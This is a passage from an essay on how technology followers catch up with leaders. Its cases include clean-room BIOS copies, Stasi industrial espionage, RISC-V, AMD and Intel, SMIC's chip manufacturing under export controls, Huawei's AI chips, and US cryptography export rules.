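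Compaq, founded by three former Texas Instruments managers, wanted to sell a portable computer that ran all the software written for the PC. In Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion*, Canion says the company's lawyers warned that anyone who had even glanced at IBM's code could taint the project. Compaq therefore had one programmer read the code and write a description of what each part did, and a second programmer, who had never seen the code, write a new program from that description.

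An entry in such a description might cover printing a letter on the screen. If a program puts the number 14 in one part of the processor and the code for a letter in another, and then calls BIOS service 16, the letter must appear at the cursor and the cursor must move one place along. The second programmer needs no other information to write the code for this. Two people who work from the same description will usually write different code, and if a few lines do match, the company can show that nobody copied them. People call the result a clean-room copy.

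Canion had the idea on 8 January 1982. Compaq announced the finished computer that November, ten months later and 15 months after the IBM PC came out. The interviewer says the team succeeded in nine months. That may refer to the whole computer, in which case the BIOS alone may have taken less time.

Phoenix Technologies, a software company in Boston, used the same method to make a BIOS that it could license to any manufacturer. It did this work from 1983 to May 1984, according to History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios*. Phoenix took the separation further than Compaq. Its engineers read IBM's manual and wrote the specification, and a single programmer, who had worked with Texas Instruments processors and not Intel's, wrote the code. Phoenix also recorded everything that passed between the engineers and the programmer.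 Its BIOS arrived 33 months after the PC, but a new PC maker could then buy a compatible BIOS instead of developing its own.

David Bradley, who wrote the original BIOS at IBM, later said in an interview quoted in Kaypro Journal's *PC BIOS* that it was "easy to work around" as a form of protection. But several companies sold PCs that ran most of IBM's software before Compaq sold one that ran practically all of it. Canion says this was because full compatibility was hard and slow to achieve, and the others were in a hurry.

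The BIOS was much easier to copy than a processor because it was tiny, IBM had published it, and it could not change much without breaking existing programs. Once other companies had matched it, they could compete with IBM on everything else. Compaq, for example, began selling a PC with Intel's 386 processor in 1986, before IBM did.

IBM tried to regain control in 1987 with the PS/2, a range of computers whose proprietary design other manufacturers had to license. In September 1988, Compaq and eight other companies announced that they would keep the existing PC design as an open standard. According to *The Man Who Beat IBM* (Edwards, 2025), IBM had offered Compaq special access to its new technology four days earlier if Compaq cancelled the announcement. Compaq refused. The companies' own BIOS programs stayed closed, but no single company now controlled what a PC had to do.

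### Copying by espionage

Western countries restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War, so its governments stole technology they could not buy. In the Soviet Union, a commission for military industry collected requests for technology from factories and ministries and passed them to the intelligence services. In the late 1960s the bloc also decided to base its main family of computers on copies of IBM's System/360.

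East Germany ran its programme in much the same way, through the Stasi, its secret police. In November 1986 the head of the optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena applied for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered information on manufacturing in May 1988, a chip in June and more of the technology in September. The first delivery had taken about a year and a half, and the factory still had to make the chip.

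East Germany's copies of processors fell further behind the originals over time. By 1980 it was producing an unlicensed copy of Zilog's Z80, a 1976 chip, but it didn't have a copy of Intel's 286, from 1982, until about 1989. The lag had grown from four years to about seven. Part of the problem was that its factories were behind, which stolen circuit diagrams couldn't fix. The Soviet Union had similar trouble. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) describes Soviet acquisitions as often leading to "technical dead-ends".

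These examples cannot show how East Germany would have done without spying. The economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson tried to find out using a Stasi database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. It lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that informants in the West sent between 1968 and 1989, each with its date, source and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson used the 2,000 most common keywords to match 151,627 of these items to 16 industries. About 100,000 concerned computers and electronics.

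They compared the flow of stolen information with total factor productivity, which measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In simplified form, their equation for each industry is

change in gap over the next 3 years = ρ × (items received in the last 3 years ÷ output) + other factors

The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity. The other factors include patents, the initial size of the gap, and anything that stayed constant within an industry or affected all industries at once. The 2017 version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson) estimated ρ at −0.049. An industry one standard deviation above the average received about 1.4 more items per million euros of output, so its gap shrank by an extra 1.4 × 0.049, or about 7 percentage points.

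The Stasi may have sent its spies wherever the West was advancing fastest, which would make spying look less useful than it was, or into industries that were about to catch up anyway, which would make it look more useful. Glitz and Meyersson therefore predicted the flow of information from things the Stasi did not choose at the time, such as where its informants of 1970 already worked, or which productive informants had recently dropped out, and the estimated effect of spying got larger. They also checked whether information sent to East Germany appeared to help 18 other countries that never received it, and overall it did not.

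*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), the final version of the paper, estimates that without spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. (*Stealing trade secrets* (American Economic Association, 2020) expresses the same result as a gain of about 15% from spying, since 1 ÷ 0.867 is 1.15.) The comparable figure in the 2017 version was only about 6%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

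The effect of the spying is clearer in electronics, the industry from which East Germany took the most. According to the 2017 version, West German productivity in the industry was 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989, and the 1989 figure would have been 6.6 without the stolen information. The spying therefore slowed the growth of the gap but did not stop it.

Two other findings help to explain why. An extra item of stolen information had about twelve times as large an effect in the quarter of cases where East Germany was closest to the West as in the quarter where it was furthest behind, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Engineers who could almost build something themselves gained the most from seeing how others had done it. Industries that received more stolen information also later applied for fewer patents, which suggests that spying replaced some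 of East Germany's own research.

Historians disagree about how well the programme worked. *Out of Sight* (2008) uses the career of one capable spy, Gerhardt Ronneberger, to question the Stasi's reputation for success. The historian Kristie Macrakis, quoted by OODA Loop, considers the copying of the IBM 360 an early success but calls East German computing "a fiasco". In the same article, Meyersson describes espionage as a way to keep up and "not a strategy to become a world leader". That seems right, and the numbers support both views. Spying can be well worth the money for a country that is losing ground, even if the country remains behind.

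But East Germany was an unusual case. Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* lists reasons the result might not apply today, including the planned economy, the trade embargo and changes in how spies work.

### What RISC-V opens

An instruction set gives each of a processor's commands its own pattern of bits. In RISC-V, the command to add two numbers takes 32 bits. Seventeen of them identify the operation. The other fifteen form three groups of five, and each group identifies one of 32 small storage slots called registers. Two of the groups show where to find the numbers, and the third shows where to put the answer. Any RISC-V processor will treat this pattern as the same command.

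The instruction set does not specify how to build the circuits that carry out commands such as addition. A cheap processor might carry out one command at a time. A fast one fetches several at once, predicts which way the program will go next, and works on later commands while earlier ones wait for data. Both give the same answers, but the fast one may be dozens of times as quick. Most of the difficulty in processor design is in what the instruction set leaves out, as was also true of the Unix manuals.

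Most computers use one of two closed instruction sets. Intel and AMD control x86, which goes back to Intel's 8086 processor. The British company Arm licenses the other, which nearly all phones use, and companies such as Apple pay for the right to design their own processors for it. Krste Asanović and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, began RISC-V in 2010 because they wanted a simple instruction set for research and teaching that they could use without anyone's permission.

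The RISC-V instruction set is open, but most fast processors that use it have closed designs. Companies such as SiFive and Tenstorrent design fast RISC-V cores (the parts of a chip that run programs) and charge other companies to use them, much as Arm does with its own cores. The main exception is XiangShan, a series of fast cores whose full designs the Chinese Academy of Sciences publishes.

We can estimate how far behind these cores are with SPECint2006, an older test that times a single core on twelve programs, including a compiler and a chess player. In December 2025 Tenstorrent offered its Ascalon core for licence and said it scored 22 points per gigahertz and ran at 2.5 gigahertz or more, which gives about 55 points at 2.5 gigahertz. In tests by the hardware site AnandTech, Intel's Core i9-9900K, from October 2018, scored about 54. Apple's A13 phone chip, from September 2019, scored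 about 53, and its successor a year later scored about 63. Ascalon was therefore about seven years behind x86 and between five and six years behind the best Arm design.

XiangShan's developers say their Kunminghu core scores about 15 points per gigahertz, or about 45 at its target speed of 3 gigahertz. Apple's A12 reached that score in 2018, so in 2025 the best open design was roughly seven years behind Arm.

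These figures are rough, because AnandTech and the designers of the RISC-V cores may have compiled the programs differently. They probably also overstate RISC-V's performance, because both RISC-V scores come from the designers and neither is a measurement of a computer that people could buy at the time. SiFive's P550 core, which went on sale on a developer board around the beginning of 2025, is rated at 8.65 points per gigahertz and ran at 1.4 gigahertz. Its score would therefore be about 12 points, less than a quarter of what Intel's chip scored in 2018.

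The instruction set probably doesn't cause most of this. The companies that design RISC-V cores are younger and have less money than Apple or Intel, and they often use older factories. A free specification spares them the licence fee and lets them share the cost of compilers and operating systems, but each still has to design a fast core. Because they sell their cores, few have a reason to give the designs away.

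### Why copies arrive late

Suppose that the leader brings out a new chip every T years, and that a copier needs C years to reproduce each one, starting on the day it goes on sale. The copier then has an equivalent of the leader's newest chip for this fraction of the time:

1 − C/T, or none at all if C is greater than T

Intel launched the 486 three and a half years after the 386, and the Pentium almost four years after the 486. AMD took more than five years to copy the 386 and four to copy the 486. The Am386 therefore came out nearly two years after the 486, and the Am486 a month after the Pentium, so AMD never had a copy of Intel's newest processor in those years. If it had copied the 486 in three years instead of four, it would have had one for about eleven months before the Pentium launched.

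Copying also got harder. The 386 had 275,000 transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip), the 486 had 1.2 million and the Pentium had 3.1 million. AMD's designers were still studying one Intel chip while Intel's were working on the next. Distillation also involves a delay, because a developer cannot train on another model's outputs until that model is running.

Compaq avoided this problem because the BIOS hardly changed, so the delay from copying it mattered only once. AMD avoided it by copying only Intel's instruction set, which also changed slowly because customers wanted their old programs to run, and designing its own hardware to run it. A company that does this can start designing a chip before its rival's exists.

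The change did not work immediately. AMD's first attempt, the K5, was late and slow. AMD then bought NexGen, a small company with a better design, and developed that design into the K6, released in 1997. For the Athlon, AMD hired engineers who had worked on Alpha, a very fast processor from the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, and licensed Digital's connection between processor and motherboard. The Athlon came out in August 1999 at 650 megahertz, when the fastest Pentium III ran at 600, and it also generally did more work per cycle. In March 2000 AMD announced a one-gigahertz processor two days before Intel did.

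In 2003 AMD extended the x86 instruction set to handle 64 bits at a time, which let programs use far more memory. Intel adopted AMD's specification the following year.

Intel's Core 2 processors took the lead in 2006, and AMD did not come close again until it launched its Zen design in 2017. A company that designs its own chips can still fall years behind if its designs are worse. But its chips do not have to come out later than its rival's, as AMD's did when it had to wait for each Intel chip to go on sale.

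## Chip manufacturing, where published knowledge was not enough

AMD's engineers could work out the circuits of Intel's 386 from chips they had bought, but they also needed a factory that could make such a chip, and AMD had one. East Germany worked from stolen diagrams, but its factories were much weaker, and it fell further behind. In the early 1950s, by contrast, newcomers could learn to make the most advanced electronic component in the world from a course, a factory visit and a book.

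### Teaching competitors to make transistors

Bell Labs invented the transistor in 1947. In April 1952 it held a course for companies that had paid $25,000 for a patent licence. According to the Computer History Museum's *1952*, more than 100 people from 40 companies came for nine days and toured the transistor factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania. Bell Labs published the proceedings, which engineers called "Ma Bell's Cookbook".

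According to PBS, AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, had two reasons to teach possible competitors. The US government was suing it for monopoly, and the president of Bell Labs wanted to show that the company shared its inventions. He also expected other laboratories to improve the transistor, which would benefit AT&T's telephone network. But in SMECC's *Attending the 1951 Symposium*, an engineer from Hughes Aircraft recalls that Bell Labs kept back its production methods at an earlier meeting and would teach them only to licensees.

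Texas Instruments, then a small company that made equipment for oil exploration, bought a licence in 1952. It also hired Gordon Teal, Bell Labs' expert on growing crystals, and in 1954 became the first company to sell silicon transistors. Sony, then called Tokyo Tsushin Kogyo, signed a licence agreement in 1953. The next year its engineer Kazuo Iwama toured American factories and sent home letters with descriptions and sketches. His colleagues in Tokyo used them to build a working transistor before he got back, and the company sold its first transistor radio in 1955.

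Both companies had competitive products within about two years. The book helped. Hiring an expert and seeing a factory also helped, because they provided tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have but documents don't convey. In 1952, one visitor could still learn a useful share of this knowledge.

### What an advanced chip takes

A modern processor has billions of transistors. A factory builds them in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, in a thousand or more steps that together take around three months. If each step ruined one chip in 1,000, 37% of the chips would survive 1,000 steps (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). For 90% to survive, the factory would have to cut the losses at each step to about one chip in 10,000.

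The most expensive machines are for lithography, which prints the pattern of each layer. The factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical and shines light on it through a patterned mask. It then washes away part of the coating and etches the silicon or metal underneath. The finest patterns are easiest to print with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines, and it depends on specialised suppliers for parts such as the mirrors. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), with a wavelength of 193 nanometres.

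The factory also needs extremely pure materials, many of which come from a few Japanese companies, and a recipe that sets the temperature, pressure, timing and chemicals for every step. Much of the tacit knowledge is about how the steps affect each other. Intel had every document about its own process, but its engineers could not be sure the documents covered every detail that mattered. It therefore adopted a policy called "Copy Exactly", under which a new factory reproduces even details like the length of pipes.

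TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has had a similar experience in Arizona, even though it had already been making the same kind of chip in Taiwan for years. It announced the project in 2020, and in July 2026, after five years of construction, its first factory there was contributing to profits but still building up its output, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). Some of the delay came from building in America rather than from the difficulty of the process. TSMC's chairman said that developing a new process, building the factories and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years (TechNews, *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場*, 2026).

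Few companies can afford this. The Chinese chip maker 和舰芯片 (HeJian) told investors in 2019 that a production line for 28-nanometre chips cost about $5 billion and one for 20-nanometre chips up to $10 billion. The nanometre figures are names for process generations, and smaller numbers mean newer processes with more densely packed transistors. TSMC's whole Arizona project, with five factories so far finished or under construction, will cost $265 billion, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

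### Why the follower pays more per chip

Yield is the share of chips that work. If fatal defects land at random on the wafer, at an average of D per square centimetre, a chip with an area of A square centimetres has this chance of escaping them:

Y = e^(−DA)

Suppose a leading manufacturer has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and a follower has 0.3. Both make the same two processor dies (pieces of silicon), one large and one small, and pay $10,000 to process each wafer. The defect rates and the price are invented, but the die sizes are roughly those in two generations of Huawei's AI chips. A wafer has room for about 106 large dies or 176 small ones, ignoring losses at the edge.

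| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Large die (665 mm²): yield | 51% | 14% |
| Working dies per wafer | 54.5 | 14.4 |
| Cost per working die | $183 | $694 |
| Small die (400 mm²): yield | 67% | 30% |
| Working dies per wafer | 118 | 53 |
| Cost per working die | $85 | $189 |

The follower pays 3.8 times as much as the leader for a large die and 2.2 times as much for a small one. If it also needs extra steps that make each wafer 20% more expensive, these ratios rise to 4.5 and 2.7.

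Huawei seems to have made this calculation. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason, because TSMC reportedly made many of the older dies, while the new ones depend much more on a Chinese factory with a less mature process. In the example above, smaller dies cut the follower's cost per square millimetre of working silicon by more than half, but they also leave each chip with less silicon to calculate with.

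Engineers raise the yield by tracing each kind of defect to a machine or step and correcting it, and they learn faster at high volume. A fault that ruins one wafer in 10,000 turns up about five times a month in a factory that processes 50,000 wafers a month, but only about once every two months in one that processes 5,000. Engineers at the smaller factory therefore have much less evidence for tracing the fault.

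High volume also spreads the cost of the equipment over more wafers. If a $10 billion production line lasts five years, it costs $2 billion a year. That is about $3,300 for each wafer at 50,000 wafers a month, or $6,700 at half that volume. HeJian warned its investors that new chip factories generally lose money at first for this reason. A follower that arrives four or five years late also faces a leader that has nearly paid for its equipment and can afford to cut prices.

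### TSMC and SMIC

TSMC was once a follower too. Shang-Yi Chiang, later its head of research, recalls in *A Trip Down TSMC Memory Lane* (James) that when he joined in 1997, the main technical conferences would not accept the company's papers. Kishimoto (2015) writes in *台湾半導体ファウンドリの技術能力の研究* that earlier research attributed TSMC's rapid progress in the 1990s largely to buying the latest equipment. Equipment makers had standardised their machines, so a buyer got good yields without inventing the methods, and Taiwan's tax incentives helped pay for the machines. Kishimoto accepts this but argues that TSMC needed its own research and production methods to keep advancing afterwards.

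TSMC's history shows that a late starter can reach the frontier in chip manufacturing if equipment makers will sell to it. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, began in 2000 with a similar plan. Both are foundries, which make chips that other companies design. SMIC keeps its processes as secret as TSMC does, so it is a closed competitor, like AMD.

A first chip shows that a company can make a working chip at least occasionally, while volume production means that customers can buy the chips in large numbers. The table gives both dates for SMIC and only the volume production dates for TSMC.

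| Process generation | TSMC, volume | SMIC, first known chip | SMIC, volume | Lag in volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2014 | 2015 | About 4 years |
| 16 nm (TSMC) or 14 nm (SMIC) | 2015 | 2019 | Late 2019 | About 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | July 2021 | 2023 | About 5 years (3 to the first chip) |
| 6 nm (TSMC) or N+3 (SMIC) | 2020 | Late 2025 | Late 2025 | About 5 years |
| 5 nm | 2020 | None by December 2026 | None | At least 6 years |
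| 3 nm | 2022 | None by December 2026 | None | At least 4 years |
| 2 nm | Late 2025 | None by December 2026 | None | At least 1 year |

Some of SMIC's dates for volume production mark an early stage of production. Patterson (2015) reported in *SMIC Mum on 28nm Revenue Prospect in 2015* that SMIC was increasing production of 28-nanometre chips in May 2015 but would not predict whether they would bring in any revenue that year. According to SMIC, its 14-nanometre process had just entered mass production in late 2019, when it contributed 1% of the quarter's wafer revenue.

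SMIC did not announce its first 7-nanometre chip. The analysis firm TechInsights found it in a Bitcoin-mining machine in 2022 and believed that SMIC had been making it since July 2021, according to Tech Wire Asia's *While the US gathers allies, China silently achieved semiconductor breakthrough*. Mining chips can be very small, which makes them a good first product for a process with many defects. At three defects per square centimetre, about 55% of chips measuring 20 square millimetres would work, but only about six in a million measuring 400 square millimetres would. Better evidence of volume production came in 2023, when TechInsights found that SMIC had made the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone with an improved version of the process called N+2.

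SMIC took two years to get from 14 to 7 nanometres. TSMC had taken three years over the same step and Samsung five, according to TechInsights estimates reported by eeNews Europe. But SMIC knew that the step was possible and what the result should look like. Early images suggested that its process was a close copy of TSMC's, according to SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*. SMIC also had tacit knowledge from TSMC, the industry leader, because SMIC's joint chief executive, Liang Mong Song, had spent many years in research there and then worked for Samsung.

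SMIC's best process at the end of 2026 was N+3, which it uses for Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner cut the chip open and measured it for *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026). They found that N+3 can fit 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 108 million of TSMC's 6-nanometre process from 2020. One set of wires is packed more tightly than in Intel's newest processors, but they call this a cherry-picked measure. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) also places N+3 well behind TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes. TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which Nvidia uses for its latest AI chips, fits about twice as many transistors as N+3 into the same area.

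Comparing chips by density alone overstates SMIC's progress, because customers also care about cost and power use. The fastest core in the Kirin 9030 uses 4.5 watts, while a low-power Apple core does 20% more work on 1 watt. Some of this difference comes from Huawei's design and some from SMIC's manufacturing, and the teardown cannot fully separate them. Other estimates of SMIC's lag also depend on what is measured. KrASIA's *China's chip capabilities just three years behind TSMC, teardown shows* bases its three-year figure on the performance of finished chips and leaves out yield. Evertiq reports that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, puts the lag in commercial manufacturing at about five years.

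### Export controls

SMIC had planned to use EUV for its 7-nanometre process. *Chinese foundry SMIC now offers 14nm FinFET risk production* (De Maesschalck, 2019) reports that it had ordered a machine from ASML by 2019. Under American pressure, the Dutch government did not allow ASML to deliver the machine. In December 2020 the United States also restricted sales to SMIC of equipment for making chips at 10 nanometres or below.

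Much broader American rules followed in October 2022. Suppliers now needed a licence to send any Chinese factory the equipment to make advanced processors at 14 or 16 nanometres and below, or certain kinds of advanced memory. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023, and the Dutch ones covered ASML's better DUV machines as well as EUV. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Chip Sector Is Five Generations Behind the World* predicted that these controls would effectively limit China to 28-nanometre chips unless it could make its own equipment or get licences.

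That prediction was wrong. SMIC already had many DUV machines, and it found ways to print finer patterns with them. One exposure in a DUV machine can print lines about 80 nanometres apart at best, and N+3 needs some that are only 32 nanometres apart. STEEL Team and colleagues inferred how SMIC makes the closest ones in its transistors:

1. It prints lines 128 nanometres apart.
2. It coats both sides of each line with a thin film and removes the line itself. Two thin lines remain for each original one, with an average spacing of 64 nanometres.
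3. It repeats the second step on the new lines, which brings the spacing down to 32 nanometres.

Every extra step adds expense, time and another chance for a defect. If the first set of lines is slightly uneven, so are all the later ones. TSMC has made similar chips both ways, and it told its shareholders that it replaced some DUV layers with EUV in its 6-nanometre process to get "better yield and shorter cycle time". SMIC therefore reached the density of that process with a method that TSMC had partly abandoned. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so outsiders can only guess how much more it pays per working chip.

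The controls explain only part of the lag. SMIC was already about four years behind in 2015 and 2019, when it could buy almost any equipment except EUV. Their effect on its later progress is clearer. TSMC went from 7 to 5 nanometres in two years with EUV, while SMIC has spent more than three years since the Mate 60 Pro improving its 7-nanometre process. STEEL Team and colleagues estimate that SMIC's next version, N+4, could match the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre process without EUV, but would be harder to develop than N+3 was. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

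Some of SMIC's know-how is now spreading within China. According to STEEL Team and colleagues, the government has directed SMIC to license N+2 and N+3 to another manufacturer, Hua Hong. Bell Labs did something a little like this in 1952, but with 40 licensees. The licensing could make China less dependent on a single company, but Hua Hong will still need suitable equipment and time to raise its yields.

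### The SkyWater design kit

A chip designer needs to know what the factory, or foundry, can make. A process design kit is a set of files with this information, including how narrow a wire may be, how close together two wires may run and how each kind of transistor behaves. It usually comes with ready-made circuits for simple jobs. Foundries normally give their kits only to customers who promise to keep them secret.

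In 2020 Google and the American foundry SkyWater published a process design kit for anyone to use. The kit contains the rules and data needed to design a chip for one of SkyWater's manufacturing processes. It let students and hobbyists design a real chip with free software and share every detail of it. Google also paid SkyWater to manufacture selected designs, provided that their designers published them.

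The kit is for a 130-nanometre process. TSMC reached that generation in 2001, according to SemiWiki's *TSMC Logic Technology Wiki*, and had just begun volume production at 5 nanometres when the kit came out. The open version was therefore about 19 years behind, and it is about 25 years behind now because the process has not changed. Chips made with this process are good enough for teaching, sensors and simple controllers, but not for running a large AI model.

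SkyWater's process was probably easier to open because it was old. Many foundries can make 130-nanometre chips, so the files contained little that a competitor would pay for, and opening them could bring SkyWater more designers and therefore more orders. But the kit describes only what SkyWater's factory can produce. As with the RISC-V instruction set, the instructions for making the chip remain closed, and somebody who wanted to build a 130-nanometre factory would learn little from the kit.

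### Huawei's chips and Chinese AI

Chinese AI laboratories, which release many of the best open-weight models, cannot freely buy the best American chips. Their main domestic alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. Its most powerful chip in 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

Huawei also cannot make enough of these chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will provide about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia's. In the full version of the analysis, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. High-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data, currently limits Huawei's output more than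 SMIC does. China's memory makers are only beginning to produce it in quantity.

Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but its estimated computing capacity is about 7% of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of the site's cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity its computers could use, and Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

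Even 7% overstates what Chinese factories have achieved. Nearly all the chips at Horinger are probably Ascend 910Cs. Huawei built many of these with processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, which it had stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI expects those stocks to run out in 2026.

Chinese laboratories use these chips mostly to run models they have already trained. Hugging Face, which hosts most open models, reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese-made chips run popular models and are beginning to be useful for training. There is much less evidence of their use in training. In a separate analysis of developers' own documents, Hugging Face found only one notable laboratory, Zhipu, that had disclosed training on Ascend chips. News reports say that DeepSeek has also done so, but DeepSeek's technical reports do not mention it. Meituan, a Chinese delivery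 company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

Running a model on weak chips is easier than training one on them, because each copy needs only a modest number of chips and a company can serve more customers by adding copies. Training a model near the frontier uses tens of thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, so slow connections or unreliable software waste much of their capacity. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", and expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips whenever they can get them.

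## Laws and lawsuits meant to hold the open version back

Export controls on chip-making equipment work because only one company makes EUV machines and the machines can't be sent over the internet. Governments and companies have also used the law against code and ideas, which are much easier to move. These legal measures can lengthen three lags. The lag in knowledge grows if outsiders cannot learn how something works. The lag in products grows if a well-known method stays out of the software available to people. The lag in use grows if people are afraid to adopt an open version that already exists.

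### Publishing cryptography

American law classed encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned the engineers' association IEEE that presenting cryptography papers at international meetings might break this law. At one such meeting that October, Martin Hellman presented two papers on behalf of his students because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

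RSA's inventors at MIT had offered to mail their paper to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. They held back several thousand copies for about four months while lawyers looked into the matter, and a journal published the paper in February 1978. That year the Justice Department advised the government that using the export rules to stop researchers from publishing would be unconstitutional. The letter therefore delayed the spread of knowledge by a few months at most.

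US export rules still classed encryption software as a munition. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email, and its source code. He hurried the release because a Senate bill would have pressed makers of encryption to give the government access to messages. Other people posted PGP on the internet, and it reached other countries within days. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether Zimmermann had broken the export rules, and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

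Programmers outside the United States kept improving PGP. The export rules restricted code on a disk but not in a book, so in 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the source code of a new version and shipped the books to Europe. Volunteers there scanned more than 6,000 pages and rebuilt the program.

Few people used PGP, probably more because it was hard to use than because of the law. When Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar tested it on twelve volunteers in the late 1990s, only about a third could sign and encrypt an email correctly within 90 minutes.

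Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the rules directly. He had written a cipher called Snuffle, and the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the code. He sued in 1995. A district judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the Constitution, and two of three appeal judges agreed in May 1999. People often cite *Bernstein v. United States* as having settled the matter, but the appeals court withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling. (Another appeals court did hold in 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the Constitution protects source code.)

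### Forty-bit keys

The export rules had much more effect on ordinary products. From 1992 a company could get quick approval to export mass-market software if its keys were only 40 bits long. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A machine that tries a billion keys a second would take 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key, about 2.3 years for every 56-bit key and around 10²² years for every 128-bit key. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser, using about 120 workstations and two larger computers for eight days.

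Everyone in the field knew how to make stronger encryption. DES and RSA had been public since the 1970s, and Netscape's American edition used 128-bit keys. But a browser and a website can only use a method that both support, so a foreign customer with the export edition got 40-bit encryption even from a bank with the strongest software available. Many Americans had the weak edition too, because to download the strong one they had to give their address and declare that they were entitled to it. Some companies sold only a weak edition everywhere to avoid maintaining two.

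The government allowed stronger keys for foreign banks in 1997 and 56-bit keys for most products at the end of 1998. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a single review, and let programmers post open source encryption online if they notified the government. The limit had kept strong encryption out of most exported browsers for about five years.

Even then, websites kept supporting the weak methods for old browsers. In 2015 researchers found that about a third of secure websites still accepted the 512-bit RSA keys that the export rules had once required. An attacker could trick some modern browsers into using such a key, and could factor it in about seven hours for around $100 of rented computing.

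In this case the law mostly held back closed products from American companies, while open ones could be written or hosted abroad. Eric Young and Tim Hudson were in Australia, where the American rules did not apply, when they wrote SSLeay, a free library of strong encryption for web software. It later became OpenSSL, which much of the web still uses. Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, kept its encryption programs on servers outside the United States. By 1999 a survey from George Washington University had found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of them with strong ciphers. American companies used such figures to argue that the rules cost them sales without keeping encryption from anyone. That argument probably did at least as much as Bernstein's lawsuit to change the government's mind.

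In 1993 the government announced the Clipper chip, an attempt to make its own kind of encryption popular. The chip used 80-bit keys, but two federal agencies would each hold half of the information needed to unlock a given chip, and would give both halves to investigators with legal authority. AT&T had planned to sell a phone encryption device that used DES, but switched to Clipper at the government's urging. In 1994 Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the scheme. Each call began with a data field that let investigators find the key, but the receiving chip checked the field with only a 16-bit code. A user could try random fields until a false one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. Clipper delayed at least one strong product, but hardly anyone outside government bought the devices, so it changed little about what most people used.

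### Two lawsuits over Unix

In 1991 the University of California released Net/2, a nearly complete version of Berkeley Unix that anyone could use for free. Berkeley Software Design (BSDi), a small company, wrote the missing files and sold the result with source code for $995, a tiny fraction of what AT&T charged for its own. In April 1992 AT&T's subsidiary Unix System Laboratories sued BSDi, alleging that it had copied AT&T's code and revealed trade secrets, and later added the university to the suit.

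In March 1993 the judge refused to stop BSDi's sales. AT&T had distributed an early version of Unix without the copyright notices that American law then required, so it had probably lost its copyright in that version. The university countersued because AT&T had used Berkeley's code without the required credit. The parties settled in early 1994. Berkeley removed three of about 18,000 files and changed some others. It also added AT&T's copyright notice to about 70 files, which remained free to distribute.

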